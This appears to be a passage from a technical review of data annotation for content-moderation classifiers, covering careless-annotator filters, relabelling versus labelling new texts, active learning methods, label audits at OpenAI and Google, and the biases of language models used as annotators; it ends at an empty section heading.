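Many filters for removing careless annotators before selection begins look for people who disagree with everyone else, which is a problem when annotators hold different views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on DICES-350, including the annotators whom its creators had removed for poor work, and on an opinion survey of 207 crowd-workers, 40 of them careless. The filters were MACE, average Cohen's kappa with other annotators, and CrowdTruth, which scores annotators by their agreement with others but allows for ambiguous texts.

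On DICES-350, MACE and kappa classified annotators most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4%. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of annotators with any of the filters moved the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators. The filters often removed annotators who disagreed and kept careless ones.

The careless annotators did not behave in the way the filters are designed to detect. Most were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of answering at random. Kappa and CrowdTruth tend to miss annotators who always give the most common answer, because such annotators agree with other people fairly often.

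This is partly reassuring for strategies that seek out minority views. A careless annotator whose answers look like everyone else's will not attract extra requests, and neither will one who always gives the most common answer. Annotators who repeat a rare answer are the main risk, and checking how much each person's answers vary can flag them. But this evidence is partly circular for DICES-350, because giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons Aroyo and colleagues excluded people. The check might also flag a sincere but very strict annotator who labels nearly everything unsafe.

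Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend evidence that doesn't depend on agreement about contested texts, such as the time spent on each item and test questions with a clear answer. For example, an annotator who calls a chatbot's pancake recipe unsafe is probably not expressing a minority view, but one who objects to a joke about arson might be.

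## Should the next label go to a new text, an old one or a different annotator?

Suppose a team can afford 300 labels for a task with two classes, and each annotator is right 70% of the time. The team can label 300 texts once each, or label 100 texts three times and take majority votes. If annotators err independently, a vote of three is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote of five annotators is right 83.7% of the time, but 300 labels then cover only 60 texts. An active learner that can return to labelled texts must choose between more texts and better labels each time it requests a label.

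### When relabelling is worth the money

Diochnos's bound for random noise implies that n labels with an error rate of η are worth roughly n(1 − 2η)² correct ones. On that measure, the 300 single labels are worth 48 correct labels, the 100 votes of three are worth 32, and the 60 votes of five are worth 27. Single labels are worth more than either set of votes at every accuracy between 50% and 100%. But the bound is a worst-case guarantee that may not describe a particular classifier, and it leaves out the cost of obtaining a text.

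*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) compared relabelling old examples with labelling new ones, using decision tree classifiers on 12 datasets with planted random errors. When new examples were free, the better option depended on how much the classifier could still gain from them. On a mushroom dataset, with annotators who were right 60% of the time and 100 examples already labelled, relabelling those 100 worked better than labelling new ones. With 80% accuracy and only 50 examples already labelled, labelling new ones worked better.

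Relabelling looks much better when examples cost money. Sheng and colleagues also tested a case where obtaining an example costs three times as much as labelling it. An example with one label then costs four units and an example with five labels costs eight, so buying five labels halves the number of examples, compared with an 80% cut when examples are free. With annotators at 60% accuracy, majority voting beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Conversations in which someone has to provoke a chatbot, like those in DICES, have costs closer to this case. A platform already has its users' posts, so its costs are closer to the case where examples are free.

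Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, studied examples that were free to obtain and drawn at random, and found that whether relabelling helps depends on the type of classifier. A flexible classifier can memorise wrong labels, while a simple one averages over them. With 500 labels at 75% accuracy, logistic regression did best with one label per example, but decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with relabelling.

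The better choice also depended on the labelling budget. In simulations with a decision tree, relabelling did better at first, but labelling each text once overtook it at around 60,000 labels when annotators were 75% accurate and at around 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. Relabelling helps less with very poor annotators because a majority vote is only slightly more accurate than each annotator alone. If three annotators are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 57% of the time.

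Fine-tuned language models are flexible, so these results seem to favour relabelling in small moderation projects. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar reached a different conclusion with neural networks in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017). Their method estimates each annotator's reliability even when no two people label the same example.

1. Train a classifier on the labels as they are.
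2. Compare each annotator's labels with the classifier's predictions, and estimate the annotator's error rates from the mismatches.
3. Use those rates to calculate how likely each class is for each example.
4. Retrain the classifier with these probabilities as weights.

For a fixed number of labels, their bound on the classifier's extra error is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per example and β is the average probability that step 3 still gives to the wrong class. The table shows this factor for two classes when the error rates are known exactly. Lower is better.

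| Annotator accuracy | One label per example | Three labels per example |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |

Khetan and colleagues conclude that one label per example is the best strategy when annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. At 70% accuracy, their upper bound on the error is smaller with relabelling, but Diochnos's is smaller with new texts. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so experiments are a better guide.

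In their experiments, single labels also gave better results than repeated ones at much lower annotator accuracies. This held on the image collection CIFAR-10 even when only a fifth of the simulated annotators were reliable and the rest picked one of the ten classes at random, and it held for real crowd labels of objects in photographs. With Dawid and Skene's older method, however, performance improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because that method can estimate annotators' reliability only from images that more than one of them labelled. Some of the benefit usually attributed to relabelling may therefore come from finding out who is reliable, which a team could do by having its annotators all label a small shared set of texts.

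### When annotators make the same mistakes

The 78.4% figure assumes that annotators make errors independently. Suppose instead that half the texts are plain, and annotators get them right 95% of the time, while the other half contain a coded slur that only 45% of annotators recognise. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote is barely more accurate than a single annotator.

| Labels per text | Texts covered by 300 labels | Majority correct, every text equally hard | Majority correct, half the texts with the slur |
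|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 60 | 83.7% | 70.3% |

Voting makes labels more accurate on the plain texts, where they were already mostly right, and less accurate on the others. A team that chose five labels per text would label 240 fewer texts for a gain of 0.3 points. Uncertainty sampling could make this worse by filling the batch with texts on which voting lowers accuracy. Sheng and colleagues expected annotators' errors to be correlated in practice but did not include this in their simulations.

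Khetan and colleagues' method has the same problem. It compares annotators with a classifier that has learned to miss the slur, so the annotators who recognise it look unreliable.

The calculation also changes if the other 30% of annotators hold a different view rather than making a mistake. Further labels on a text then measure how people's views on it are split, which is why DAAL collects them.

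### Returning to the same text without end

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) show in *Re-Active Learning* that learning can stop altogether when uncertainty sampling chooses from all the texts, labelled or not. Suppose the text nearest the boundary has a predicted probability of harm of 0.52 and three "harmful" labels. A fourth label can't change the majority label, so the training data and the retrained classifier stay the same, and uncertainty sampling selects the same text again. Such loops occurred often in their experiments.

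Training on every label separately, as Baumler and colleagues did, is not guaranteed to solve this problem. If annotators are evenly split on a text, each new pair of opposing labels keeps the prediction near 0.5.

Choosing the texts with the most mixed labels causes a similar problem. If annotators are right 60% of the time, the votes on a text settle near 60–40, so their entropy stays high even after a thousand labels have made the answer clear. A unanimous vote of three is wrong 23% of the time if the classes are equally common, but its entropy is zero, so the text is never chosen for another label. Sheng and colleagues found that this rule put most of the labels on a few examples and eventually did worse than labeling the examples in turn.

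They replaced entropy with an estimate of the chance that the majority is wrong. To calculate it, they first treated every possible split of opinion as equally likely, then updated on the votes and computed the probability that the true majority is on the other side.

| Votes | Entropy (bits) | Estimated chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
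| 60–40 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A text with 60–40 votes now drops down the list, whereas ranking by entropy would have kept it near the top. "Wrong" here means a larger group of similar annotators would vote the other way, so the estimate misses any mistake that most of them share.

The best rule in these tests multiplied this estimate by the classifier's uncertainty and took the square root, so an example scored low if either was low. When annotators were 60% accurate, average accuracy over the 12 datasets was 79.5% for the combined rule, 78.8% for the classifier's uncertainty alone, 76.4% for the vote estimate alone and 73.7% for taking turns. Every example started with three labels, and the rules only determined which examples got more.

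### Scoring a label by its effect on the classifier

Lin and colleagues first tried choosing between old and new texts with a weighted average of two entropies, one from the classifier's prediction and one from the labels. This method is sensitive to the weight. An unlabelled text has the highest possible label entropy, so if label entropy is weighted heavily enough, the learner never relabels anything.

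Their main proposal, impact sampling, asks how much a label could change the classifier's predictions.

1. Train the classifier on the current labels.
2. For a candidate text, train it again as if the next label were "harmful", and once more as if it were "harmless".
3. For each of the two, measure the share of texts whose predicted class changes.
4. Combine the two shares into a score, either by weighting them by how likely each label is or by taking the larger one.

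A text with three matching labels scores zero because one more label can't overturn the vote, so the learner picks another text. But a text with two wrong labels also scores zero, because correcting it takes several more labels and the first alone doesn't change the majority. The researchers therefore calculate the effect of overturning the vote and divide it by the number of labels this would take.

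Suppose labeling a new text could change 3% of predictions, and overturning the label on an old text would change 8%. The old text's score is that 8% divided by the number of opposing labels needed to overturn its current label. If the old text has one label, overturning it takes two opposing labels, so it scores 4% and the learner relabels it. If it has three matching labels, overturning them takes four, so it scores 2% and the learner labels the new text instead.

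In simulations with 25% random errors and a budget of 1,000 labels, the strongest version of impact sampling clearly beat uncertainty sampling without relabelling when the data had 90 features. All the methods performed about the same with ten features. In tests on two datasets with real annotators, impact sampling was significantly better on sentences that may or may not state where someone was born, each labelled by ten crowd-workers, but the difference was not significant on photographs of galaxies.

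Impact sampling is slow because it trains the classifier twice for each candidate. On the birthplace sentences, choosing 1,000 labels took more than seven hours, or about 26 seconds each, even though the learner considered only seven candidates at a time. Uncertainty sampling took about three and a half minutes. These times are for logistic regression, and retraining a language model for every candidate would take far longer. For problems too large for impact sampling, Lin and colleagues recommend uncertainty sampling without relabelling, though they expect it to need significantly more labels.

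### ActiveLab

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, get a similar comparison from a single round of training. Both work at Cleanlab, a company that sells data-cleaning software. Their method gives each text a score for how secure its current label is, and requests labels for the texts with the lowest scores. For a text with no labels,

s = (w_M × p_max + w̄ / K) / (w_M + w̄)

Here p_max is the classifier's highest class probability, K is the number of classes, w_M is the classifier's weight, and w̄ is the weight of an average annotator. The term w̄/K acts like an extra annotator who assigns every class the same probability, and it lowers the score when there is little other evidence.

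For a text that already has labels, ActiveLab first settles on a consensus class c, using the labels and the classifier's prediction together. The score is then

s = (w_M × p_c + w̄ / K + Σ wⱼqⱼ) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ wⱼ)

where p_c is the classifier's probability for the consensus class and wⱼ is the weight of annotator j. If annotator j chose the consensus class, qⱼ is P, the average rate at which annotators agree. If not, qⱼ is (1 − P)/(K − 1). The weights come from the data: an annotator gets more weight for agreeing with colleagues on shared texts, and the classifier for matching the consensus.

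The example has two classes, a classifier with weight 1, annotators with weight 0.5 each and P = 0.8. The classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7 in every row of the table.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.633 |
| One label, "harmful" | 0.675 |
| One label, "harmless" | 0.525 |
| Ten labels, six "harmful" and four "harmless" | 0.577 |

ActiveLab would relabel the text whose only annotator disagrees with the classifier before labelling the new text. It would leave the text whose only annotator agrees with the classifier until later.

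The last row shows a possible problem for harmful text. Goh and Mueller intend ActiveLab to give fundamentally difficult examples lower priority as labels accumulate. But with these weights, the score of a text that divides people 60–40 settles at 0.56 however many labels it gets, so it is chosen before any new text on which the classifier is more than 59% confident. If few new texts fall below that confidence, the learner will keep requesting labels for the divisive one.

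The weights may also work poorly when harm is rare, because they depend on how each annotator's agreement compares with that of someone who always gives the most common answer. If 95% of consensus labels are "harmless", an annotator who agrees with colleagues 96% of the time gets a weight of 0.2, and one who agrees 94% of the time gets −0.2 by the published formula.

Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on sensor readings from a robot, with random errors added, and on CIFAR-10H, a set of images that each have many human labels. ActiveLab produced more accurate classifiers than random selection, entropy sampling and a method designed for relabelling. Part of the gain may come from how ActiveLab combines labels, since the competing methods used majority votes.

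Goh and Mueller also used the robot data, with different error rates, to compare ActiveLab with entropy sampling restricted to new examples. ActiveLab did at least as well at every rate, and its lead grew as the error rate rose. They consider relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. That threshold is a rough guide at best, because the pool had only 1,500 new examples and the two methods differed in how they chose examples as well as in whether they could relabel. Neither of the datasets in the study contains text.

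### Correcting labels that already exist

Platforms often have many labels from moderators' past decisions. Relabelling all of them would cost too much, but active learning can select which ones to check. Pelicon, Karan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Denoising Labeled Data for Comment Moderation Using Active Learning*, with Croatian comments from the news site 24sata. Many of the errors are offensive comments labelled "not offensive" by default, because moderators never see some comments at busy times.

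Three trained annotators first relabelled 2,200 comments, of which 1,700 were for training and the rest for validation and testing. In each of ten rounds, a selection method picked 50 more comments from the uncorrected stock, one annotator relabelled them, and the researchers retrained a multilingual language model. They compared three methods:

- **DBAL** (Deep Bayesian Active Learning) runs the model ten times on each comment with random parts switched off and picks the comments whose predictions vary most.
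- **VoG** (Variance of Gradients) takes 20 snapshots of the model during training, measures how sensitive each one is to small changes in the comment's representation, and picks the comments where this sensitivity varies most.
- **BADGE**, which Baumler and colleagues also tried, picks comments that would cause large and varied changes to the last layer of the model.

VoG reached the highest macro-F1, even though BADGE corrected the most labels. About half of the comments BADGE selected changed class in each round, but it became less useful after five rounds. DBAL did no better than adding random comments with their original labels.

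When the researchers added the comments chosen by VoG and BADGE without correcting them, the advantage over random comments disappeared, so correction was necessary. Pelicon and colleagues did not try correcting randomly chosen comments, so we can't tell whether using VoG and BADGE to choose them was necessary too. The test set also has only 250 comments, which gives a measured accuracy of 80% a margin of error of about five percentage points.

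San Gil, Pernisch and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Dark Web Classifier with Active Learning and Annotation Error Detection*, provide a direct measurement of how active learning attracts bad labels. They worked with 13,422 web pages, labelled by type of crime, from a company that monitors the dark web. When they inspected 1,000 random pages by hand, 76% had correct labels. Among pages selected by an active learning rule that looks for high loss, only 45% did. The remainder includes pages that nobody could label properly, such as login screens, as well as plain mistakes and hard cases. (The study's breakdown of the problems among the selected pages does not add up, so only the total is usable.)

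San Gil and colleagues propose a system that selects pages by active learning, has people label them, and then runs software that flags suspicious labels for review. The best detector, Datamap Confidence, flags labels to which the model assigned a low probability throughout training. Across the whole dataset, about 71% of the pages it flagged had a problem, three times the 24% expected from random checks. Among the actively selected pages, 75% of those it flagged had a problem, compared with 55% of all selected pages. The detector therefore adds less where problems are most common, probably because it and the selection rule both tend to pick pages that are hard for the model to classify. San Gil and colleagues mostly tested the two parts separately and did not measure how much the full system improves the classifier.

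### Choosing an annotator by accuracy and cost

Asking a more accurate annotator can also improve a label. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive Learning*, dropped the assumption of a single annotator who is always right, always answers and charges the same each time. They chose the text and annotator together, weighing the expected value of the answer against its price within a fixed budget.

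By the measure from Diochnos's bound, a label from an annotator who is right 95% of the time is worth 0.9² = 0.81 of a correct label, and one from an annotator who is right 70% of the time is worth 0.4² = 0.16. If errors are random, it is therefore worth paying the better annotator about five times as much per label.

Ahadi and colleagues take up the case where each text gets only one label and each annotator can handle a limited number of texts per round. Their method, OLAS, needs a noise function ε(a, e) for the chance of a wrong label, which falls with the annotator's accuracy a and rises with the model's entropy e on the text, scaled from 0 to 1. One of the functions they use is

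ε(a, e) = e(1 − a)

The aim is to make the least reliable label in the batch as reliable as possible. They prove that the best assignment is the same for every such function. The most accurate annotator gets the most uncertain text, the next most accurate gets the next most uncertain, and so on. With accuracies of 95%, 80% and 60% and entropies of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the chances of error are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08. Reversing the assignment would raise the highest chance of error from 0.12 to 0.40.

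OLAS also changes which texts the learner selects. It selects those with the highest entropy, but rejects any pairing of text and annotator whose chance of error is above a limit β. With β = 0.2, the annotator who is 60% accurate can't receive a text with an entropy above 0.5.

In simulations on five datasets, OLAS had the best or nearly the best F1 score. On Spambase, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, it scored 0.949 under both noise functions, while the best of seven alternatives scored 0.939 under one and 0.382 under the other. These results provide little evidence about how OLAS would perform with real annotators. The simulation made a label wrong whenever its chance of error reached 0.2, and OLAS was set to reject labels whose chance of error was above the same value, so it received almost no wrong labels. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two thresholds overlap.

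A test with music clips is more informative. It used labels from 44 crowd-workers with an average accuracy of 73%, but a fitted noise function supplied the label whenever a worker had not labelled the selected clip.

| Choice of clips | Choice of annotator | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | By accuracy | 0.690 |
| OLAS | By accuracy | 0.682 |
| Random | By accuracy | 0.677 |
| Entropy | Random | 0.671 |
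| Random | Random | 0.650 |
| Entropy | Several, with majority vote | 0.577 |

Choosing annotators by accuracy added about two to three points, and OLAS's limit on noise added nothing. Majority voting did worst because the same number of labels covered far fewer clips. In another test, on car warranty claims from Ford with simulated annotators, OLAS scored 0.103 and the two closest alternatives scored 0.101. The difference was not significant.

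Sending hard texts to accurate annotators makes sense if a team can measure accuracy properly. Ahadi and colleagues suggest using a set of texts labelled by experts. If the reference labels came from majority votes instead, annotators who recognise the coded slur would get low accuracy scores. Posts containing it would then go to annotators who miss it, and with one label per text, nobody would check their answers.

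## How do moderation systems get reliable labels for the texts a model selects?

To measure annotators' accuracy, a team needs some labels it already trusts. Companies that run moderation systems get these mostly from detailed rules, audits and policy experts rather than from extra annotator votes. They now use language models for part of the labelling.

### How OpenAI chose texts to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the classifier that OpenAI offered at the time to developers for screening text. It gives a separate probability for each of eight categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. Some of these are rare. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, or about four and two prompts in every 10,000.

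The team chose texts for labelling in three steps.

1. **Score.** The latest model scores a large random sample of real traffic, with personal information masked.
2. **Select.** Three selection rules run side by side. One picks texts at random, one picks at random from texts with a high score in some category, and one uses uncertainty sampling, taking the texts with scores closest to 0.5.
3. **Rebalance.** The team pools the selected texts and samples from them again, with weights based on the square root of how many texts share some piece of metadata. If one source supplied 10,000 candidates and another 100, the first would get ten times as many places as the second instead of a hundred times.

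Markov and colleagues tested this mixture against random sampling, starting both methods with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and the researchers used each method to choose about 2,000 of them for labelling.

| Category | Random sampling | Mixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
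| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | 40.5% |

A round of random sampling therefore yielded about two texts on self-harm, while a round of mixed selection yielded 37. After three rounds, the classifier trained on the mixed selection was better in every category, and Markov and colleagues report up to a tenfold improvement for rare ones. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of harmful texts a classifier finds and the share of its flags that are correct, across all cutoffs.

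The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from uncertainty sampling, because the three selection rules ran together. If the model's probabilities are accurate, half of the texts with scores near 0.5 are harmful, and more of those with high scores are, so selecting either group could have produced a batch that was 40% harmful. Markov and colleagues also don't compare label error rates in the two arms, although the selected texts were probably harder to label. The estimates for the rarest categories may also be unreliable. The validation set had about 5,500 texts from real traffic, and if the team drew them at random, only about five would have involved self-harm.

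### Rules and audits

OpenAI's labelling was prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense, because annotators applied a written policy. The policy divides each main type of harm into subcategories. For example, it distinguishes between calls for violence against a group, derogatory stereotypes, and hateful statements quoted for comment. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made annotators fall back on their own judgement, and that the model learned poorly from the resulting inconsistent labels. They held regular calibration sessions to review borderline texts and cases where the outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors, then added definitions and examples to the instructions.

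The auditors also checked samples of the labels. Accuracy is a poor measure for this, for the same reason that raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare. If 0.1% of texts involve self-harm, an annotator who never uses that label is right 99.9% of the time. The team used the F1 score instead, which ignores texts that both people consider harmless:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If the auditor's answers are treated as correct, TP is the number of harmful texts the annotator caught, FP is the number of texts the annotator wrongly marked as harmful, and FN is the number of harmful texts the annotator missed. The annotator who never uses the self-harm label scores zero.

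For each category, an audit covered ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model gave a probability of harm above 50%. Suppose the auditor confirms that eight of the first ten are harmful. In the second ten, the auditor finds seven harmful texts, and the annotators had labelled five of those harmful and none of the other three. The annotators then have 13 true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, which gives an F1 score of 26/30, or 0.87. From the separate scores for each category, the team could see where annotators needed retraining.

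Ten texts are a small sample. If 80% of an annotator's "harmful" labels are correct, an audit of ten could easily confirm anything from six to all of them. The audit can also overlook a coded slur that annotators miss. A model trained on their labels will probably give posts with the slur a low score. Those posts then enter neither half of the audit, because no annotator labelled them harmful and their scores are low.

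Google used similar controls in a system that detects offensive pairings of search queries and advertisements, such as a "night out" dress shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing User Safety*). The team settled conflicting labels by majority vote, periodically tested annotators on unambiguous examples, and kept labels only from those who did well. Experts then reviewed labels that looked wrong, such as those that contradicted a confident prediction from an early model. Kumar and colleagues treat disagreement on borderline pairs as noise. In their first system, deeper models often just became more confident in wrong predictions, and oversampling the few offensive examples tended to amplify the errors among them. They concluded that the quality of the human labels limited performance.

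### Checking labels with two models

Markov and colleagues also used models to look for errors that the audits had missed. They periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the texts in the other half. A flexible model can memorise wrong labels, so its agreement with its own training labels is weak evidence that they are correct. The team flagged every text whose label contradicted the model's prediction. Auditors then checked a random portion of these texts, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

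Suppose the models flag 400 texts and auditors check 100. If they find 35 wrong labels, all 400 texts go back to annotators. If they find 25, the other 300 texts don't go back, even though they probably contain about 75 wrong labels. The threshold is a sensible way to save money, because most of the relabelling would be wasted if few flagged labels were wrong.

The cross-check works well for isolated errors, since the other labels on similar texts contradict them. It can't find an error that occurs throughout the data. If 70% of annotators miss the coded slur, the models flag the 30% of labels that are correct and not the wrong ones. An auditor who knows the slur would at least keep the correct labels from being overturned.

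The cross-check may also flag legitimate disagreement. Suppose 1,000 texts have one label each, and people agree on 800 of them, apart from 2% careless errors, but split 60–40 on the other 200. A model that predicts the majority view on every text would flag about 16 careless errors and 80 minority labels, so five in six flags would reflect a difference of judgement. If new annotators then relabelled the 80 texts with minority labels, about 48 would switch to the majority label. The minority's share of labels on the 200 disputed texts would fall from 40% to 16%, and a classifier trained on the result would greatly underestimate how much people disagree.

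If the written policy determines how to label a text, an auditor can tell which label is right, and relabelling corrects an error. If the policy has a gap, the auditor's answer is a new rule and should be added to the instructions, which is the purpose of the calibration sessions. But if a classifier is meant to predict how people's opinions vary, replacing annotators' labels with the auditor's would destroy the information it needs.

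In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar split to keep some of this information. The team found that the proportion of harmful examples in the training data affected how tolerant a safety classifier was. They divided the data in half and, by changing the mix of examples, trained a strict and a loose model on each half. Each pair of models then labelled the other half. The team labelled texts "controversial" when the strict and loose predictions differed, instead of forcing them into safe or unsafe. This class marks texts whose label depends on how strict a model is, and these may not be the texts that people disagree about.

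### Expert labels for confusable pairs

Google's advertising team instead spent its labelling effort on a few hundred texts that policy experts could judge carefully. Krause and Chang (2025) describe the method in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, using clickbait as the example.

1. **Label the pool by machine.** A language model labels a large collection of ads from a written description of clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads are clickbait, and the model misses many of them.
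2. **Group similar ads.** Software clusters the ads labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately, then looks for places where clusters from the two sets overlap.
3. **Find close pairs.** Within each overlap, it picks out ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. If there are too many for the experts, it prefers pairs that represent a larger area of the collection.
4. **Ask experts.** Policy experts label the chosen ads. A random part of these labels is for testing and the rest is for training.
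5. **Repeat.** The team fine-tunes the model on the training labels and starts again, until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other or stops improving.

When two nearly identical ads have opposite labels, the model may have mislabeled one of them, or the ads may lie on opposite sides of a real boundary, like the Fox News tweet with and without "(metaphorically)". An expert's answer is useful in both cases. Like uncertainty sampling, the method concentrates on texts near the boundary, but it takes pairs from different clusters so that experts don't label only one kind of ad.

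Krause and Chang tested this with two small language models on two ad-safety tasks of different difficulty. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels for each task. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

| Comparison | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
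| Larger model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model, with 3.25 billion parameters, agreed with experts 55 to 65% more after training on fewer than 500 expert-labelled ads than after training on 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model, with 1.8 billion, did about equally well with either set, so a few hundred ads could still replace the crowd labels. The improvement on the harder task is uncertain because the test set had only about 150 ads. The kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, as large as the improvement.

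Two experts rated each ad, so the easier task, which used about 650 ads including the test set, needed around 1,300 expert judgements. Even with two experts per ad, expert labelling would cost less than crowd labelling unless each expert judgement cost more than about 77 times as much as a crowd label.

This experiment changed both how the ads were selected and the quality of their labels, so it doesn't show which produced the gain. The class balance also changed, from about 5% violations in the crowd-labelled ads to about 40% in the selected ones. Two more training sets would separate the effects of selection and label quality, one with crowd labels on the selected ads and one with expert labels on the same number of random ads. The test ads came from the same selection process as the expert training set, which favoured the models trained on similar borderline cases. The crowd-trained models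 might compare better on ordinary ads.

Krause and Chang say that in their experience expert agreement has to exceed a kappa of about 0.8 before the method reliably beats crowd labels. They report no experiment that varies label quality, and the method did better on their harder task, where expert agreement was 0.78. The figure seems best read as one company's rule of thumb.

OpenAI's results provide some separate evidence that label quality matters. Markov and colleagues had a language model write examples of harmful and harmless text, and took each label from the prompt without checking it. When they added twice as many of these examples as they had properly labelled ones, the classifier got worse. They suspect label noise, though differences between artificial text and real traffic could also have contributed. They note that most studies reporting benefits from such data started with very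 few good labels.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can label a whole pool for much less than people would charge, and without fatigue or distress. But its errors may be more consistent than people's, and majority voting relies on errors being independent. If a model gives the same wrong labels to 30% of texts every time, three runs will agree perfectly and still be right only 70% of the time, so high agreement shows only that the labels are repeatable.

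Different models can also share errors, although the five models that labelled BeaverTails did not always agree. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) used agreement between models to build a moderation classifier for Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Three language models labelled 138,000 forum comments, and the researchers trained the main classifier only on the 72% of texts where all three chose the same label. They dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe, which they noticed because they had labelled 200 difficult texts themselves. Running Llama 2 again would not have revealed the problem, because its labels were highly consistent.

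Foo and Khoo then paid 95 people who understood Singlish to label 11,997 of the texts, with three people per text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe or unsafe only 52.9% of the time. On 3,332 texts, or 28% of the sample, the three people agreed with each other and so did the three models. The people's label matched the models' on 94.1% of these. The models labelled only about 6% of the full dataset unsafe, so many of the matches may be plainly harmless comments. Foo and Khoo acknowledge that they can't assess the models' labels on contentious texts, which are the ones uncertainty sampling would tend to choose.

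Kumar and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model to rate query-ad pairs and give its reasons, and compared it with subject experts on borderline examples. When the model and an expert disagreed, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often. The researchers then used the model as the judge in a live test of a new filter, which cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80%.

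The filter was trained on labels produced by another Gemini model. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a different architecture to reduce the risk that it would make the same mistakes as the filter. However, both are derived from Gemini and may share errors that come from its training data, in which case the judge would miss some of the same offensive ads as the filter. A sample of live results labelled by people would be a stronger check.

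### How "you" misleads language models

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a consistent error of this kind. They compared language models with crowd annotators on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news sites. Each comment usually had four annotators, and it counts as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
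|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with its own second run | 0.93 |
| One crowd annotator with the majority of the others | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the crowd, flagging equally many comments | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with the crowd, flagging equally many comments | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with the crowd, using its own judgement | 0.25 |

Across all the settings tested, language models had kappas of 0.10 to 0.33 with the crowd, lower than a single person's. Using its own judgement, Haiku flagged 22% of comments, while the crowd considered 7.6% toxic. About 78% of Haiku's flags were on comments the crowd had called non-toxic.

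Many of these false alarms came from the word "you". The next table shows how often each annotator flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic.

| Annotator | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| One crowd annotator | 6% | 10% |

Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". To test whether "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" (and similar forms) in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a discussion. The share of these replies that Haiku labelled toxic fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

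The crowd's majority label is an imperfect standard, especially with four votes, and the models could have detected hostility that people missed. But the pattern was just as strong on comments where no annotator had reported anything toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive. Haiku's labels also showed toxicity rising deeper in discussions, but annotators who had seen the preceding comment, and so knew whom a reply addressed, didn't report that rise.

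Combining models might not solve the problem, because all seven that Yue and Vance tested had the same bias. When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did, its false alarm rate was 3.3 to 5.1 times as high on comments with at least four such words as on comments with none. Five were small open models and the other two came from one company, so the figures may not apply to every current model.

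Better agreement could also come with more bias. Replies deep in a discussion contain more second-person words, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with depth, although it fell slightly in the crowd's labels. Giving Haiku eight labelled examples raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but strengthened this false trend. Telling it that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also strengthened the trend. A team that chose the prompt with the highest kappa would have picked one of the more biased options.

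In conversations with chatbots, Haiku did not flag safe turns more often when the turns contained "you". A team therefore can't assume that an LLM annotator checked on one kind of text will make the same errors on another.

### A class for borderline texts

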